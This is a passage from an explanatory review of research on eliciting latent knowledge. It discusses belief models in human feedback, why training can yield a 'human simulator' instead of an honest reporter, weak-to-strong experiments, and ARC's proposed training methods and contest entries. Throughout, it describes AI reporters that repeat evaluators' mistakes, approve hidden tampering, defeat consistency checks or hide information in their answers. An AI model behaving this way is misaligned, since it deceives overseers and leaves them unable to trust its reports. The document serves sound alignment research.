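The harm done by a wrong belief model depends on how much the judge's beliefs differ between logs. Suppose the developer's figures for the log example are each off by six points, at 84 percent instead of 90 after a clean log and 11 percent instead of 5 after an error log. Solving the equations then gives s ≈ 1.17 and f ≈ −1.16, which would make little difference to training.

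Another judge might have the same values but learn little from logs, thinking success 55 percent likely after a clean log and 45 percent likely after one with an error. This judge's ratings would be 0.1 and −0.1. If the developer is again wrong by six points and uses 49 and 51 percent, the solution is s = −5 and f = 5, and the developer will train the agent to fail. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the modelled beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But their bound becomes weaker as the equations come closer to having no unique solution.

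The developer may not be able to detect a wrong model of the judge's beliefs from the ratings alone. The ratings in the log example also fit a judge who wants the agent to fail and who takes a clean log as proof of failure and an error message as proof of success. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a person's values and way of choosing cannot both be learned from their choices without further assumptions. The developer therefore needs other evidence about the judge's beliefs.

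*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes that people's preferences depend on what they think the agent can do, as well as on what they think happened. A judge might prefer a slow, safe route because the agent seems too clumsy for the fast one. A developer who overlooked this would conclude that the judge likes slow routes.

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* takes a related approach by adjusting the Bradley-Terry model, the usual formula for turning values into choices, to represent annotators' knowledge and judgement. Such an adjustment needs to capture both the size and the direction of people's errors, because giving less weight to unreliable judges would not correct the rating of a clean log that misleads every judge in the same way.

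### Where a belief model could come from

The most direct way to learn what judges believe is to ask them. Before some of the judges give a rating, a developer could ask them what they think happened, and use their replies to predict what other judges will believe. This takes time, and the replies cover only the possibilities the developer thought to ask about.

Lang and Forré propose giving a foundation model, a large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots, the complete record of an episode and using its internal representations as λ(ξ). To obtain e(ξ), the developer adapts the model so that its representations reflect what the judge would believe, perhaps by prompting it to consider the judge's point of view, finetuning it, or using an earlier, less capable version. The developer then fits a linear probe, a weighted sum of the internal features, to predict the judge's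 feedback from e(ξ), and applies the same weights to λ(ξ). If a hidden failure appears as success in e(ξ) but as failure in λ(ξ), its score falls, as in the log example.

This could fail without any sign in the ratings. If the adaptation has no effect, e(ξ) and λ(ξ) are identical and the probe reproduces the judge's mistakes. Even if the adaptation works, the probe may rely on a feature such as "the log is clean", which is the same in both. An earlier version of the model may also be a poor substitute for a person, because the two may miss different things.

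Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and leave experiments to future work. The 2024 paper's experiments used simulated judges and two toy problems. Neither paper provides evidence that the correction works on a language model trained with real people's ratings.

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether current models can infer mistaken beliefs. It contains 390 test cases in which a user asks for the wrong thing because of a false belief. In one, a program reports a missing module, so the user asks the agent to reinstall a package. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Compared with asking only for a solution, telling models to first infer the user's beliefs and background and then use them raised the average solution score by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and by 11.6 for the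 open model Qwen3.8-27B.

These gains suggest that prompting a model to consider someone's beliefs can change how it handles a problem, which modestly supports Lang and Forré's idea of a belief prompt. But Ruan and colleagues had a language model write the beliefs that count as correct. Human raters found them plausible, but no real user held them. A model could score well because its assumptions about people match those of the model that wrote the answers, so a developer using it to correct ratings would need to check it against what actual judges believe. The benchmark also does not test whether a model's internal representations change in the way the linear probe requires.

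Even a perfect model of the judge's beliefs provides only e(ξ), and the correction also needs λ(ξ), an account of what really happened. In the log example, the equations give the value of a failure, −1, but don't identify which clean logs conceal one. Lang and Forré rely on the foundation model for this, so the model must have access to the full record, understand it, and represent the hidden failure in a form that the probe can use. Lang and colleagues mention that the judge could instead question the agent about what happened. This might avoid modelling the judge's beliefs, but it brings back the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

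In the vault example, the method recovers the owner's preference for the real diamond over a fake, which he could simply have told the developer. Knowing which videos are faked would be more useful, but his ratings do not show this. The method helps more when people can recognise a good outcome but cannot easily write down what makes it good, and when a trustworthy record exists that they had no time to read. An example is a complete system log of several thousand lines, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

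## Why training on correct labels can still produce a predictor of human judgements

A developer with no trustworthy record of events has to get the facts from the model. But even if all of a reporter's training labels are correct, the human simulator and the direct translator fit them equally well, so something else must determine which one training produces. In 2021 Christiano gave two reasons to fear that training would produce the human simulator.

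### Length and labelling errors

Christiano's first reason is that the human simulator may be simpler. Both reporters rely on the same world model, and a good one already models people, including those who write the labels. The human simulator only has to look up what they would answer. The direct translator needs rules for translating the world model into ordinary language. Those rules have to capture what the words mean, and he saw no clear way to write them down briefly.

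He illustrated the difference with made-up figures. The world model takes N bits to specify, where N is a trillion. The part that predicts human answers takes another 1,000 bits, and the part that translates takes 10,000. The totals are

- N + 1,000 bits for the human simulator;
- N + 10,000 bits for the direct translator.

The gap is less than a hundred-millionth of either total. But a simplicity prior halves a program's starting probability for every extra bit, so N cancels out and the human simulator starts 2^9,000 times as probable as the direct translator. Labels that both reporters predict equally well leave that ratio unchanged.

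Christiano's second reason is that some labels will be wrong. The human simulator predicts the mistakes people tend to make and the direct translator does not, so each such mistake counts against the direct translator. Suppose each reporter assigns 99 percent probability to the answer it predicts. The human simulator then gives each mistaken label of this kind 99 times the probability that the direct translator does, an advantage of about 6.6 bits. Even if the direct translator started with a lead of 9,000 bits, about 1,360 such mistakes would erase it. A developer who keeps collecting labels without addressing these mistakes will therefore end up with the human simulator, whichever reporter training favoured at the start. Random slips, such as pressing the wrong key, do not have this effect because neither reporter can predict them.

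The argument from length is less secure. Nobody has measured either length in a real network, and gradient descent, the gradual adjustment by which networks learn, does not search for the shortest program. The figures also assume that the world model gives the direct translator no help with language. Evan Hubinger, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, examined that assumption after working on the problem with Christiano. He wrote the two reporters as short programs that take some data x and a question q. In one line each, they are

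M₊(x, q) = f₊(q, deduction(world_model(x)))

M₋(x, q) = f₋(q, deduction(world_model(x))).

Both programs build a model of the world from x and deduce further statements from it. In the direct translator, M₊, the last step f₊ turns the question q into a logical statement, checks it against the deductions and puts the result into words. In the human simulator, M₋, the last step f₋ searches the deductions for a statement about what a person would reply to q, and copies that reply. This step can treat q as a string of characters without representing what it means.

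Since the programs differ only in the last step, the comparison depends on how long f₊ and f₋ are given the world model. A world model that includes people must contain a great deal about how they use language, and f₊ could reuse it. Hubinger finds it very plausible that this would eliminate all of f₊'s extra length. With Christiano's figures, that would require 9,000 of f₊'s 10,000 bits to come from the world model.

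He also describes two cases in which it would not. If the world model represents people as collections of neurons, f₊ cannot easily read off what their words mean. If it represents them as reasoning in language, it also represents their biases, and the simplest f₊ would copy both and give the same answers as f₋. Even if f₊ does make up for all of its added complexity, it only ties with f₋, so training would not favor the direct translator.

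### A dictionary that makes the labels true

A translator is a reporter that answers by matching the words in a question to parts of the predictor. Even if a developer could guarantee that training produces a translator, they would still need to make sure that it matches words to the right parts. Logicians call an assignment of words to things an interpretation, and the same sentence can be true under one interpretation and false under another. Training on labels rewards any interpretation that makes the labelled answers true.

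In the vault, "the diamond is on the pedestal" should refer to whatever the predictor uses to represent the diamond's location. A reporter might instead connect the sentence to the part that represents a diamond in the camera's picture. All its training answers would still be true, but it would also call the diamond safe after a theft hidden by a perfectly faked picture. It would be reading the predictor accurately while giving the sentence the wrong meaning. If the labels contained mistakes, that wrong meaning could even fit them better than the right one.

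More labels and a penalty on complicated reporters would remove most accidental matches. For example, an interpretation in which "diamond" refers to the predictor's representation of eggs would soon fail, because diamonds and eggs rarely behave alike for long. But these measures might not remove a reporter that works out what the teacher would say and then constructs an interpretation that makes it true. Such constructions are possible in principle, since Gödel's completeness theorem implies that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", is true under some interpretation.

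The camera example seems the more serious threat. Gödel's theorem guarantees an interpretation over some collection of objects, but those objects need not be the parts of a particular finite network. A reporter that first predicted the teacher and then built a dictionary would probably also be longer than a plain human simulator. A reporter can confuse the diamond with its picture without building such a dictionary. In Christiano's terms, the developer has to obtain the right correspondence c, but cannot identify it from the labels if a wrong one fits them equally well.

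### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues formalize the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show what influences what. Some variables describe the world, some are decisions by an AI agent, and one is the utility, the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

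Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather. It receives a report with measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, all of which depend partly on whether the sun was shining. The developers can observe the measurements but not the sunshine, so sunshine is a latent variable for them. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility, because the developers cannot base a score directly on what they do not observe. They can reward correct answers about temperature and hope that the AI will also give its best guess about the sun.

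The ideal agent in this framework is honest and robustly capable. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable. A robustly capable agent chooses the best strategy for every distribution, meaning every way the variables might behave. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check the agent's answers against another station. Once a robustly capable agent learns of the fault, it stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

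The evaluator, the person or mechanism that scores the answers, rewards those that match its own best guess. An agent that always gives that guess is an evaluation simulator, a category that includes human simulators.

One theorem applies when the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can predict some of them. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator, because only an agent that repeats those mistakes gets the highest possible score. This is Christiano's point about labelling errors, applied to the limiting case of an agent that scores perfectly.

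The main theorem covers correct labels. It has three premises:

- the training score rewards agreement with the evaluator's best guess;
- the evaluator makes no mistakes on the training distributions, but does make mistakes on at least one other distribution;
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions.

Under these premises, the strategy may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

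The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable answer with the goal of matching the evaluator. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, the same answers are best for both goals, so we cannot tell from the training scores which one an agent has. An agent could have a correct model of the world and match the evaluator perfectly on every distribution. During training it would be as capable as an honest agent, so an indifferent strategy may output it. On the distribution where the evaluator is wrong, the agent would repeat the error. For instance, it might learn to check programs from an engineer's correct labels, and later approve a program whose bug is too subtle for the engineer to find.

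The theorem depends mostly on the premise of indifference. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. Once the proof has established that an evaluation simulator is among the robustly capable agents, the conclusion follows from this definition. The theorem therefore describes precisely what the labels leave undetermined, but it provides no information about what gradient descent tends to find.

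Friedl and colleagues also state the result more strongly, claiming that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. That follows only if every such strategy is indifferent, which is doubtful. Even if two networks give identical answers throughout training, gradient descent may reach one far more often than the other, perhaps because it is simpler or closer to the starting point. If developers understood this tendency well enough to know that it always excluded simulators, their strategy would not be indifferent. Nobody understands it that well at present, so the premise fairly describes what developers know, though that could change.

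The other assumptions matter less to the conclusion. The agent and the developers are assumed to recognise the same variables, and each question to refer unambiguously to one of them, so the wrong-dictionary problem does not arise. The theorem about predictable mistakes also requires that the agent's answers affect only its score, but the main theorem does not.

The main theorem rules out only a guarantee that a strategy will produce an honest agent. It would hold whether the strategy produced one 99 times in 100 or never. It also doesn't imply that a method must fail if it uses the network's internal computation as well as its answers, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the theorem so far. Experiments are still needed to find out how often training produces a direct translator.

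### Beating the teacher is not enough

A model trained on people's answers can be more accurate than those people even if it only predicts what they would say, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it is doing anything else. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, explains why. The simplest reason is that averaging reduces noise. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority answer is right 78 percent of the time, and so is a model that predicts the majority answer perfectly. A predictor can also answer each question as the relevant specialist would, or combine facts that no single person knows all of.

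Cunningham also imagines a language model that has learned from astronomical records to predict the planets better than any astronomer can. It would use the astronomers' theory if someone asked where Venus will be on 16 June, because people answer such questions that way, but it would use its own better predictions to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A human simulator could likewise have the right answer available and still answer a question as a human would.

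An experiment to tell the two reporters apart would therefore need questions that the model has worked out correctly but that the judges reliably get wrong in a way the model can predict. A direct translator would answer these questions correctly, while a human simulator would repeat the judges' errors. The experimenters would also have to keep these questions out of the training data, because the wrong labels would reward the human simulator.

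### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by replacing the human judge with a small model. They trained a weak model on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained a stronger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, which gave an estimate of the best the student could do. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which uses the same design, writes the measure of success as

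performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 70 percent and the model trained on correct answers 80 percent, the student has recovered half the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained by a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors but sometimes more than 40 percent from supervisors closer to their own size. Students usually recovered only about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even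 when these contradicted the labels. For the weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language datasets from about 25 to nearly 80 percent.

Without that term, the students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

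That last finding is encouraging, but the experiment leaves out the human simulator's main advantage. Christiano's argument from length assumes that the world model already contains a model of the judge. A strong language model has been trained on a great deal of text about people, but probably on little that would help it predict the mistakes of one small network, so it would have to learn those mistakes from the labels to imitate its supervisor. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate.

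They also point out that the students had already learned from text written by people who could do these tasks. A student might therefore beat its supervisor by predicting what a competent person would say. Although the experiment can show whether a student copies the weak model, it cannot distinguish a direct translator from a simulator of competent people.

Later explanations of why students outperform their supervisors add to this concern. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) cites theoretical work in which the gain arises when the strong model cannot fit the weak model's mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one. As an invented example, suppose one supervisor is wrong on 10 percent of questions and the student can represent all of its errors. Another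 is wrong on 20 percent, but the student can represent only a quarter of them. The student would inherit errors on 10 percent of questions from the first supervisor and 5 percent from the second.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists two other explanations from earlier work: the student trains under stronger restrictions than its teacher, or training stops before the student has fully absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper instead studies a student of the same type as its teacher, trained to completion on a limited number of examples that the teacher labelled.

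If the gain depends on the student being unable to represent its supervisor's mistakes, the gain should shrink when the supervisor is a person and the student has a detailed model of people. Human misjudgements would be among the errors the student could represent best. This is only an inference, because much of the theory concerns linear regression and other simple models. But it makes success with a small network as supervisor weak evidence about success with a human judge.

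*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tested another explanation for the gains, that the supervisor and the student have different knowledge. It paired each of four supervisors with 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of three students with 7 to 9 billion, and tested the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 study. The gains depended on how complementary the two models' knowledge was. This would explain how a student that starts at 60 percent could learn from a supervisor at 70 percent and reach 75. A student that predicted competent people could also combine two sources of knowledge, so these results do not distinguish between the two reporters either.

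### Easy questions and hard ones

Training a reporter only on questions that people can label reliably avoids the weak supervisor's errors, but the evidence is mixed on whether the training carries over to harder questions. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that models trained on easy examples often did about as well on hard examples as models trained on hard ones. They used seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on human standards such as school grade. They also argued that easy data can be the better choice even for a developer who cares only about hard questions, because hard data usually costs more and contains more errors.

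Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached the less hopeful conclusion that neither easy nor hard training data gave consistent improvements across the whole range of difficulty. They ranked the examples in six datasets by difficulty, using the results of thousands of language models and item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from who answers it correctly.

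The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues count a question as hard if many models get it wrong. A model may fail such a question because it has not worked out the answer, and then it has no latent knowledge to report. The vault's owner needs help with questions that are hard for him but easy for the predictor. Hase and colleagues' human measures of difficulty come closer to this, but experts could still answer their hard questions, so a model that simulated those experts would answer them correctly too.

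Experiments on reasoning tasks have the same limitation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 tasks of limited complexity, such as planning problems with few steps. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on worked answers improved their performance on more complex tasks, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. But people can solve longer planning problems given enough time, so the correct answer is also the answer a careful person would give. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models learned to answer correctly or to predict what a careful person would answer.

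*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that good performance on loosely defined tasks, such as essay writing, is not better evidence of transfer to questions that people cannot judge. Nobody can write down a test for a good essay, but people can judge writing reliably, so training on human feedback for similar tasks explains the results without any such transfer. The paper also points out that if transfer were predictable, nobody would need to evaluate answers to the hard questions. But someone has to evaluate some of those answers to find out whether transfer is predictable.

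In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment that comes closer to separating the reporters. In one method, they train a linear probe on simple statements that one number is larger than another, then use it to judge harder material. They also test several methods that use no labels.

In one test, each mathematics problem came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and the prompt indicated that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. A direct translator would ignore the character, but the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to a random solution changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, so irrelevant features did not all have the same effect.

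Another test used public statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the probe trained on numbers followed political leaning more closely than correctness. The probe did better at recognising malicious sequences of computer commands. With Llama 3.1 70B, it had an 87 percent chance of ranking a random safe sequence above a random malicious one. The chance was 67 percent with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, although another method had reached 75 percent with that model.

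These results show that a method trained on correct labels can follow something other than the truth, and the test with the character suggests that this could be a person's opinion. However, the prompt stated the character's opinion, while a human simulator would have to infer from the evidence what a judge would believe. Canavan and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning the whole model, the kind of training in which Burns and colleagues found students copying their supervisors' errors.

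## Training methods meant to favour the intended answer

Labels alone do not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, so a developer who wants the direct translator has to change something else about the training. In 2021 and 2022, Christiano, ARC and the entrants to its contest proposed many such changes and tested them in thought experiments. Christiano and colleagues describe the procedure as a game between a builder, who proposes a training method, and a breaker, who describes a predictor for which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The breaker needs only one plausible case, because the aim is a method that works however the predictor reasons. A method that fails this test might still work on most real networks.

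### Two heads that must agree

Before the SmartVault report, Christiano had proposed a method to offset the human simulator's advantage of being shorter than the direct translator. The direct translator specifies human language twice, in its model of the people who speak it and in its translation rules. Christiano wanted to use the rules to help specify the model of people, so that the length saved there would offset the length the rules add.

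In his model, two output parts, called heads, share one world model. One head gives the intended answer and the other predicts what a person would say. The method treats the parameters as if they were drawn at random in two stages. The first stage draws both heads and the half of the world model that contains nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage draws the rest, repeating until the two heads agree on all the training questions. The learner then searches for the parameters most likely to have produced the training data in this way.

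With the made-up figures from the previous section (N bits for the world model, 10,000 for translating and 1,000 for predicting people), the costs are

- N/2 + 11,000 bits in the first stage;
- N/2 − 10,000 bits in the second;
- N + 1,000 bits in total.

The 10,000-bit reduction comes from the repeated draws. A random draw would produce the right 10,000-bit translation rules about once in 2^10,000 attempts. Christiano assumes that randomly drawn people would use words according to those rules about as rarely. Discarding all the draws in which the heads disagree therefore makes each remaining draw 2^10,000 times as probable as before. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for a plain human simulator.

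Christiano expected a tie at best. Training can always make the heads agree by building a copy of one inside the other, so requiring agreement can offset at most the added complexity of the intended head. The method is also hard to compute, because the learner has to estimate how rare agreement is, and that estimate changes with every update. He hoped that alternating small updates to the two groups of parameters would be enough.

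To break the tie, he added a second way of labelling. In the simple process, a person on the scene answers the question. In the careful process, people collect camera footage, many witnesses' answers and computer records, and work out the answer with the help of AI systems. A small dataset contains only questions the simple process gets right. A larger one adds some questions, perhaps a tenth as many, where the careful process has shown the simple one's answer to be wrong. The heads have to agree on the small dataset, but the head that gives the answers has to fit the larger one.

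Suppose that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits and predicting the careful one takes 2,000.

| Head that gives the answers | Head it must agree with | Total cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Simple | N + 11,000 − 10,000 = N + 1,000 |
| Careful | Careful | N + 2,000 |
| Careful | Intended | N + 12,000 − 10,000 = N + 2,000 |
| Careful | Simple | At least N + 2,000, minus what agreement saves |
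| Simple | Any | Ruled out, because it gets the added questions wrong |

Training favours the intended head if agreement between the careful and simple processes saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano thought this plausible because the two processes usually give the same answer, so their agreement is not very surprising. The simple process must also be easier to predict than the careful one. He expected it to be, because the careful process uses AI assistants, and a model cannot easily simulate another model as large as itself. But he worried that predicting the simple process efficiently might require equally complicated tricks, and he called the whole set of assumptions somewhat heroic.

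### Attacks on the two-headed model

In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, Hubinger looked for human simulators that could save bits in the same way. The repeated draws can enforce any condition that takes few bits to state, not only agreement between the heads. A human simulator could move its entire world model to the second stage and require it to be internally consistent. A direct translator could require both consistency and agreement, but the two conditions might overlap. If consistency already determines much of how people use language, agreement no longer saves the full 10,000 bits, and the direct translator needs more bits than the human simulator.

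A human simulator could also impose a more damaging condition, requiring its world model to predict one part of every training input from the rest. This might determine most of the world model, including the language, leaving almost nothing for agreement to save. Hubinger proposed checking agreement on all possible inputs instead of only those in the dataset, so that the condition would contain no information about the data.

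That remedy needs an exception for questions that people could not understand, since the heads should disagree on those. The exception creates a loophole, because a model of people who understand nothing meets the requirement automatically and is very short. Hubinger called this the "rocks for brains" problem and considered it basically fatal to that version of the method. A less extreme loophole is a model in which people never cause events that are complicated to describe. For example, nobody in it would choose to live for a million years, so the model would not have to specify what such a person would say.

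Christiano thought the method might fail when the model and the judge have different concepts. The intended head then has to include the correspondence c, which may be long, while the human simulator has to include the judge's world model to interpret the video as the judge would. Since c and the AI's world model together largely determine the judge's world model, requiring the two heads to match might again offset some of the added description length. But people presumably arrive at their world models by something like a search for simple ones that predict well. A random simple world model is therefore a fairly good guess at the judge's, whereas there is no particular reason a random c would lead to anything like it. The human simulator could then still have the shorter description, even after the offset. Christiano was not sure of this argument, and it is hard to check without a concrete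 pair of world models.

### Richer data and better-informed people

One way to avoid the tie is to train on cases where a person watching the video would give the wrong answer but someone else knows the right one. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the watchers, and label the results. Suppose there are a hundred ways to hack the camera. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An equally clever watcher thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that simulates the watcher will get this case wrong.

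But a reporter could simulate a watcher who checks all hundred. This reporter would make a mistake only when the operator had fooled the predictor too, and the direct translator would make the same mistake. So the new data do not favour the direct translator. The simulating reporter would still miss an attack based on, for example, a property of transistors that no human knows about.

The next step is to teach people about transistors. AI assistants could help them do experiments and learn new theories, and people would then label cases with that better understanding. Christiano and colleagues still see a gap, even assuming for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and work as well as possible. Gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with much less computation than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take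 far less computation to train than one that can also explain why. If the developer can use only a little more computation than it took to train the predictor, the predictor may contain knowledge that the assisted humans lack. A reporter that simulates the best-informed humans this computation can produce would then fit every label and still miss some tampering.

The conclusion depends on the budget being limited. A developer that spent ten times as much on explanations as on prediction might close the gap, but could lose out to competitors that did not.

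### Penalties on the reporter

If the human simulator and the direct translator fit the labels equally well, a developer can add a penalty to the training objective for some property that only the human simulator has. Length is an obvious candidate if the human simulator cannot reuse the predictor's model of people. The simulator then has to contain a full model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms.

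However, the definitions can become arbitrarily long as the predictor becomes more detailed. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. In their example, people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block, and explain these counts by objects that drift, flicker and collide. The human simulator has to know how the objects behave, while the direct translator has to know exactly which cells make up each object, so the translator's length grows in proportion to the size of the objects. If the objects are big enough, the penalty favours the simulator.

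A penalty on computing time seems more promising. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to interpret the video as a person would, while a direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. The translator loses this advantage if each look-up has to combine a large share of a predictor's ten trillion variables and the training videos are fairly easy to interpret. Christiano and colleagues thought a carefully designed dataset might restore it, but the dataset would need cases where inferring the answer from the video is very slow and the predictor has already computed it. An encrypted message would not work, because neither reporter could read it.

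They also considered penalising use of the later stages of the predictor's computation. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen that tears an hour later. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the human simulator needs the later computation of whether the screen will tear, because that determines what a person would believe.

Sometimes what people will believe is settled before what actually happens. For example, a robber might first rig the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steal the diamond only if he is sure of getting away with it. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to think the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is still undecided. A reporter can save time by answering "safe" as soon as it can show that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is. This reporter will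 mostly behave like a direct translator, but it will go wrong when someone has rigged the camera.

A direct translator is also tied to one predictor, because it depends on exactly what each internal variable means, whereas a human simulator needs only the video and would work with many predictors. A developer could therefore penalise reporters that work with too many. But a human simulator could avoid this penalty by making a few spot checks on the predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever the checks failed. If the predictor is simple to describe, as a model of physics might be, these checks add little to the simulator's length.

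### Checking answers against each other

The penalties so far concern how a reporter arrives at one answer, but comparing answers across many cases can reveal something that no single answer does. In the earlier example, X is an innocent-looking feature that the predictor connects with tampering and the judge does not. When X is present, the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases, and in those cases the human simulator gives even odds to tampering and to real protection. Averaged over all the cases with X, it gives each a probability of about 25 percent, but it gives almost no probability to both happening in the same case. If the two were independent, both would happen in about 6 percent of cases.

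The direct translator gives 49 percent for tampering, 1 percent for real protection and about 0.5 percent for both, as expected if the two are independent. A strong negative correlation between them therefore suggests that the reporter is guessing at causes from the video, and the developer can penalise that correlation.

Christiano and colleagues doubt that such checks would be enough. A reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them until the suspicious correlations disappeared. To do this, it would have to find where the judge's probabilities are wrong, but it might not need the full predictor. Even if the predictor were a trillion times the size of the judge's world model, a model only twice the size of the judge's might reveal enough errors with very little computation. They say this argument is far from conclusive, and that some consistency check may yet make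 honesty the policy that requires the least computation.

The argument also assumes that the reporter can anticipate the checks. A developer could keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing. This would catch a reporter that had learned to pass particular checks, but not one that was consistently wrong.

### Judging a hypothesis instead of each answer

Imitative generalisation gives people something different to judge. The system searches for a hypothesis about the world, in a form that people can use, that would have helped them predict the data. They then answer questions with its help. In a simple version, the system looks for the hypothesis z with the highest score:

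score(z) = ln P_judge(z) + Σ ln P_judge(video | actions, z).

P_judge(z) is how plausible the judge finds the hypothesis z, and the sum is over the recorded videos. Asking people to test every candidate hypothesis would take too long, so a network learns to predict what they would expect if they accepted a given hypothesis.

Suppose the system proposes that X corrupts the camera (the figures here are invented). The judge gives this a chance of one in a thousand, a penalty of 6.9 nats. The diamond looks safe in 20 of the 40 recordings with X. The judge would have given it a 2 percent chance of looking safe each time without the hypothesis, and 50 percent with it. The hypothesis therefore raises the log-likelihood of the recordings by 20 ln(0.50/0.02) + 20 ln(0.50/0.98) ≈ 50.9 nats, which far exceeds the penalty. People who accept it will suspect tampering whenever they see X, even though they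 would never have discovered the connection on their own.

The hypothesis that X helps the vault stop robbers would explain the 40 recordings equally well. Only P_judge(z) distinguishes the two hypotheses, so the result depends on which one people find more plausible. That is better than relying on whatever is easiest for a network to represent, but people may judge plausibility poorly when a mechanism is unfamiliar. Adding detail to the hypothesis could help, provided the detail predicts something else the judge can observe.

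Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection. The hypothesis that predicts best may not refer to diamonds or robbers at all, or may use those words with new meanings. People could then use it to predict the video very accurately and still not know how to tell whether the diamond was there. They would again have to find the correspondence between two world models.

A partial reply is that finding a world model may be much harder than understanding one that is already available. Christiano and colleagues imagine aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe, along with a way of displaying the result. It might have taken us tens of thousands of years to discover the rules ourselves, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of the program represented tables and people, and the right match might be obvious once we saw it. They were not satisfied with this reply, because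 nobody has explained how people would know that the match was right. If someone could, developers could turn the explanation into a training objective.

Christiano also considered applying the method to the correspondence itself, though he had no algorithm for doing so. People would then judge a readable account of how the model's concepts relate to theirs. This seems more feasible than reading the whole world model, because people already have the concepts on one side of the account.

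### The prize entries

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest in January and February 2022 and received 197 proposals. It gave prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them and honourable mentions to another 24, and spent $274,000 in all. To win a prize, a proposal had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published, but there were new counterexamples to the winning proposals.

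Several entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A direct translator's answers can vary in this way even when the video stays the same. But a reporter can vary its answers without making them more accurate. If a person who had seen the video would think tampering 50 percent likely, the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and report tampering in half of such cases. Its answers would then be highly sensitive to the internal state but no more accurate than a coin toss. These entries received only honourable mentions.

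Rewarding useful variation is harder to cheat. In the most popular family of winning entries, a second AI uses the reporter's answers to perform a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if the answers help. Random answers would be difficult to use. A reporter could still hide information in its choice of words, so the better entries limited it to a few possible answers and required them to be consistent. ARC replied that the reporter could hide the information in its answers about facts that the video does not determine, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A developer can avoid questions about the moon, but the video also does not determine whether someone has tampered with the camera, and the reporter could hide information in that answer too.

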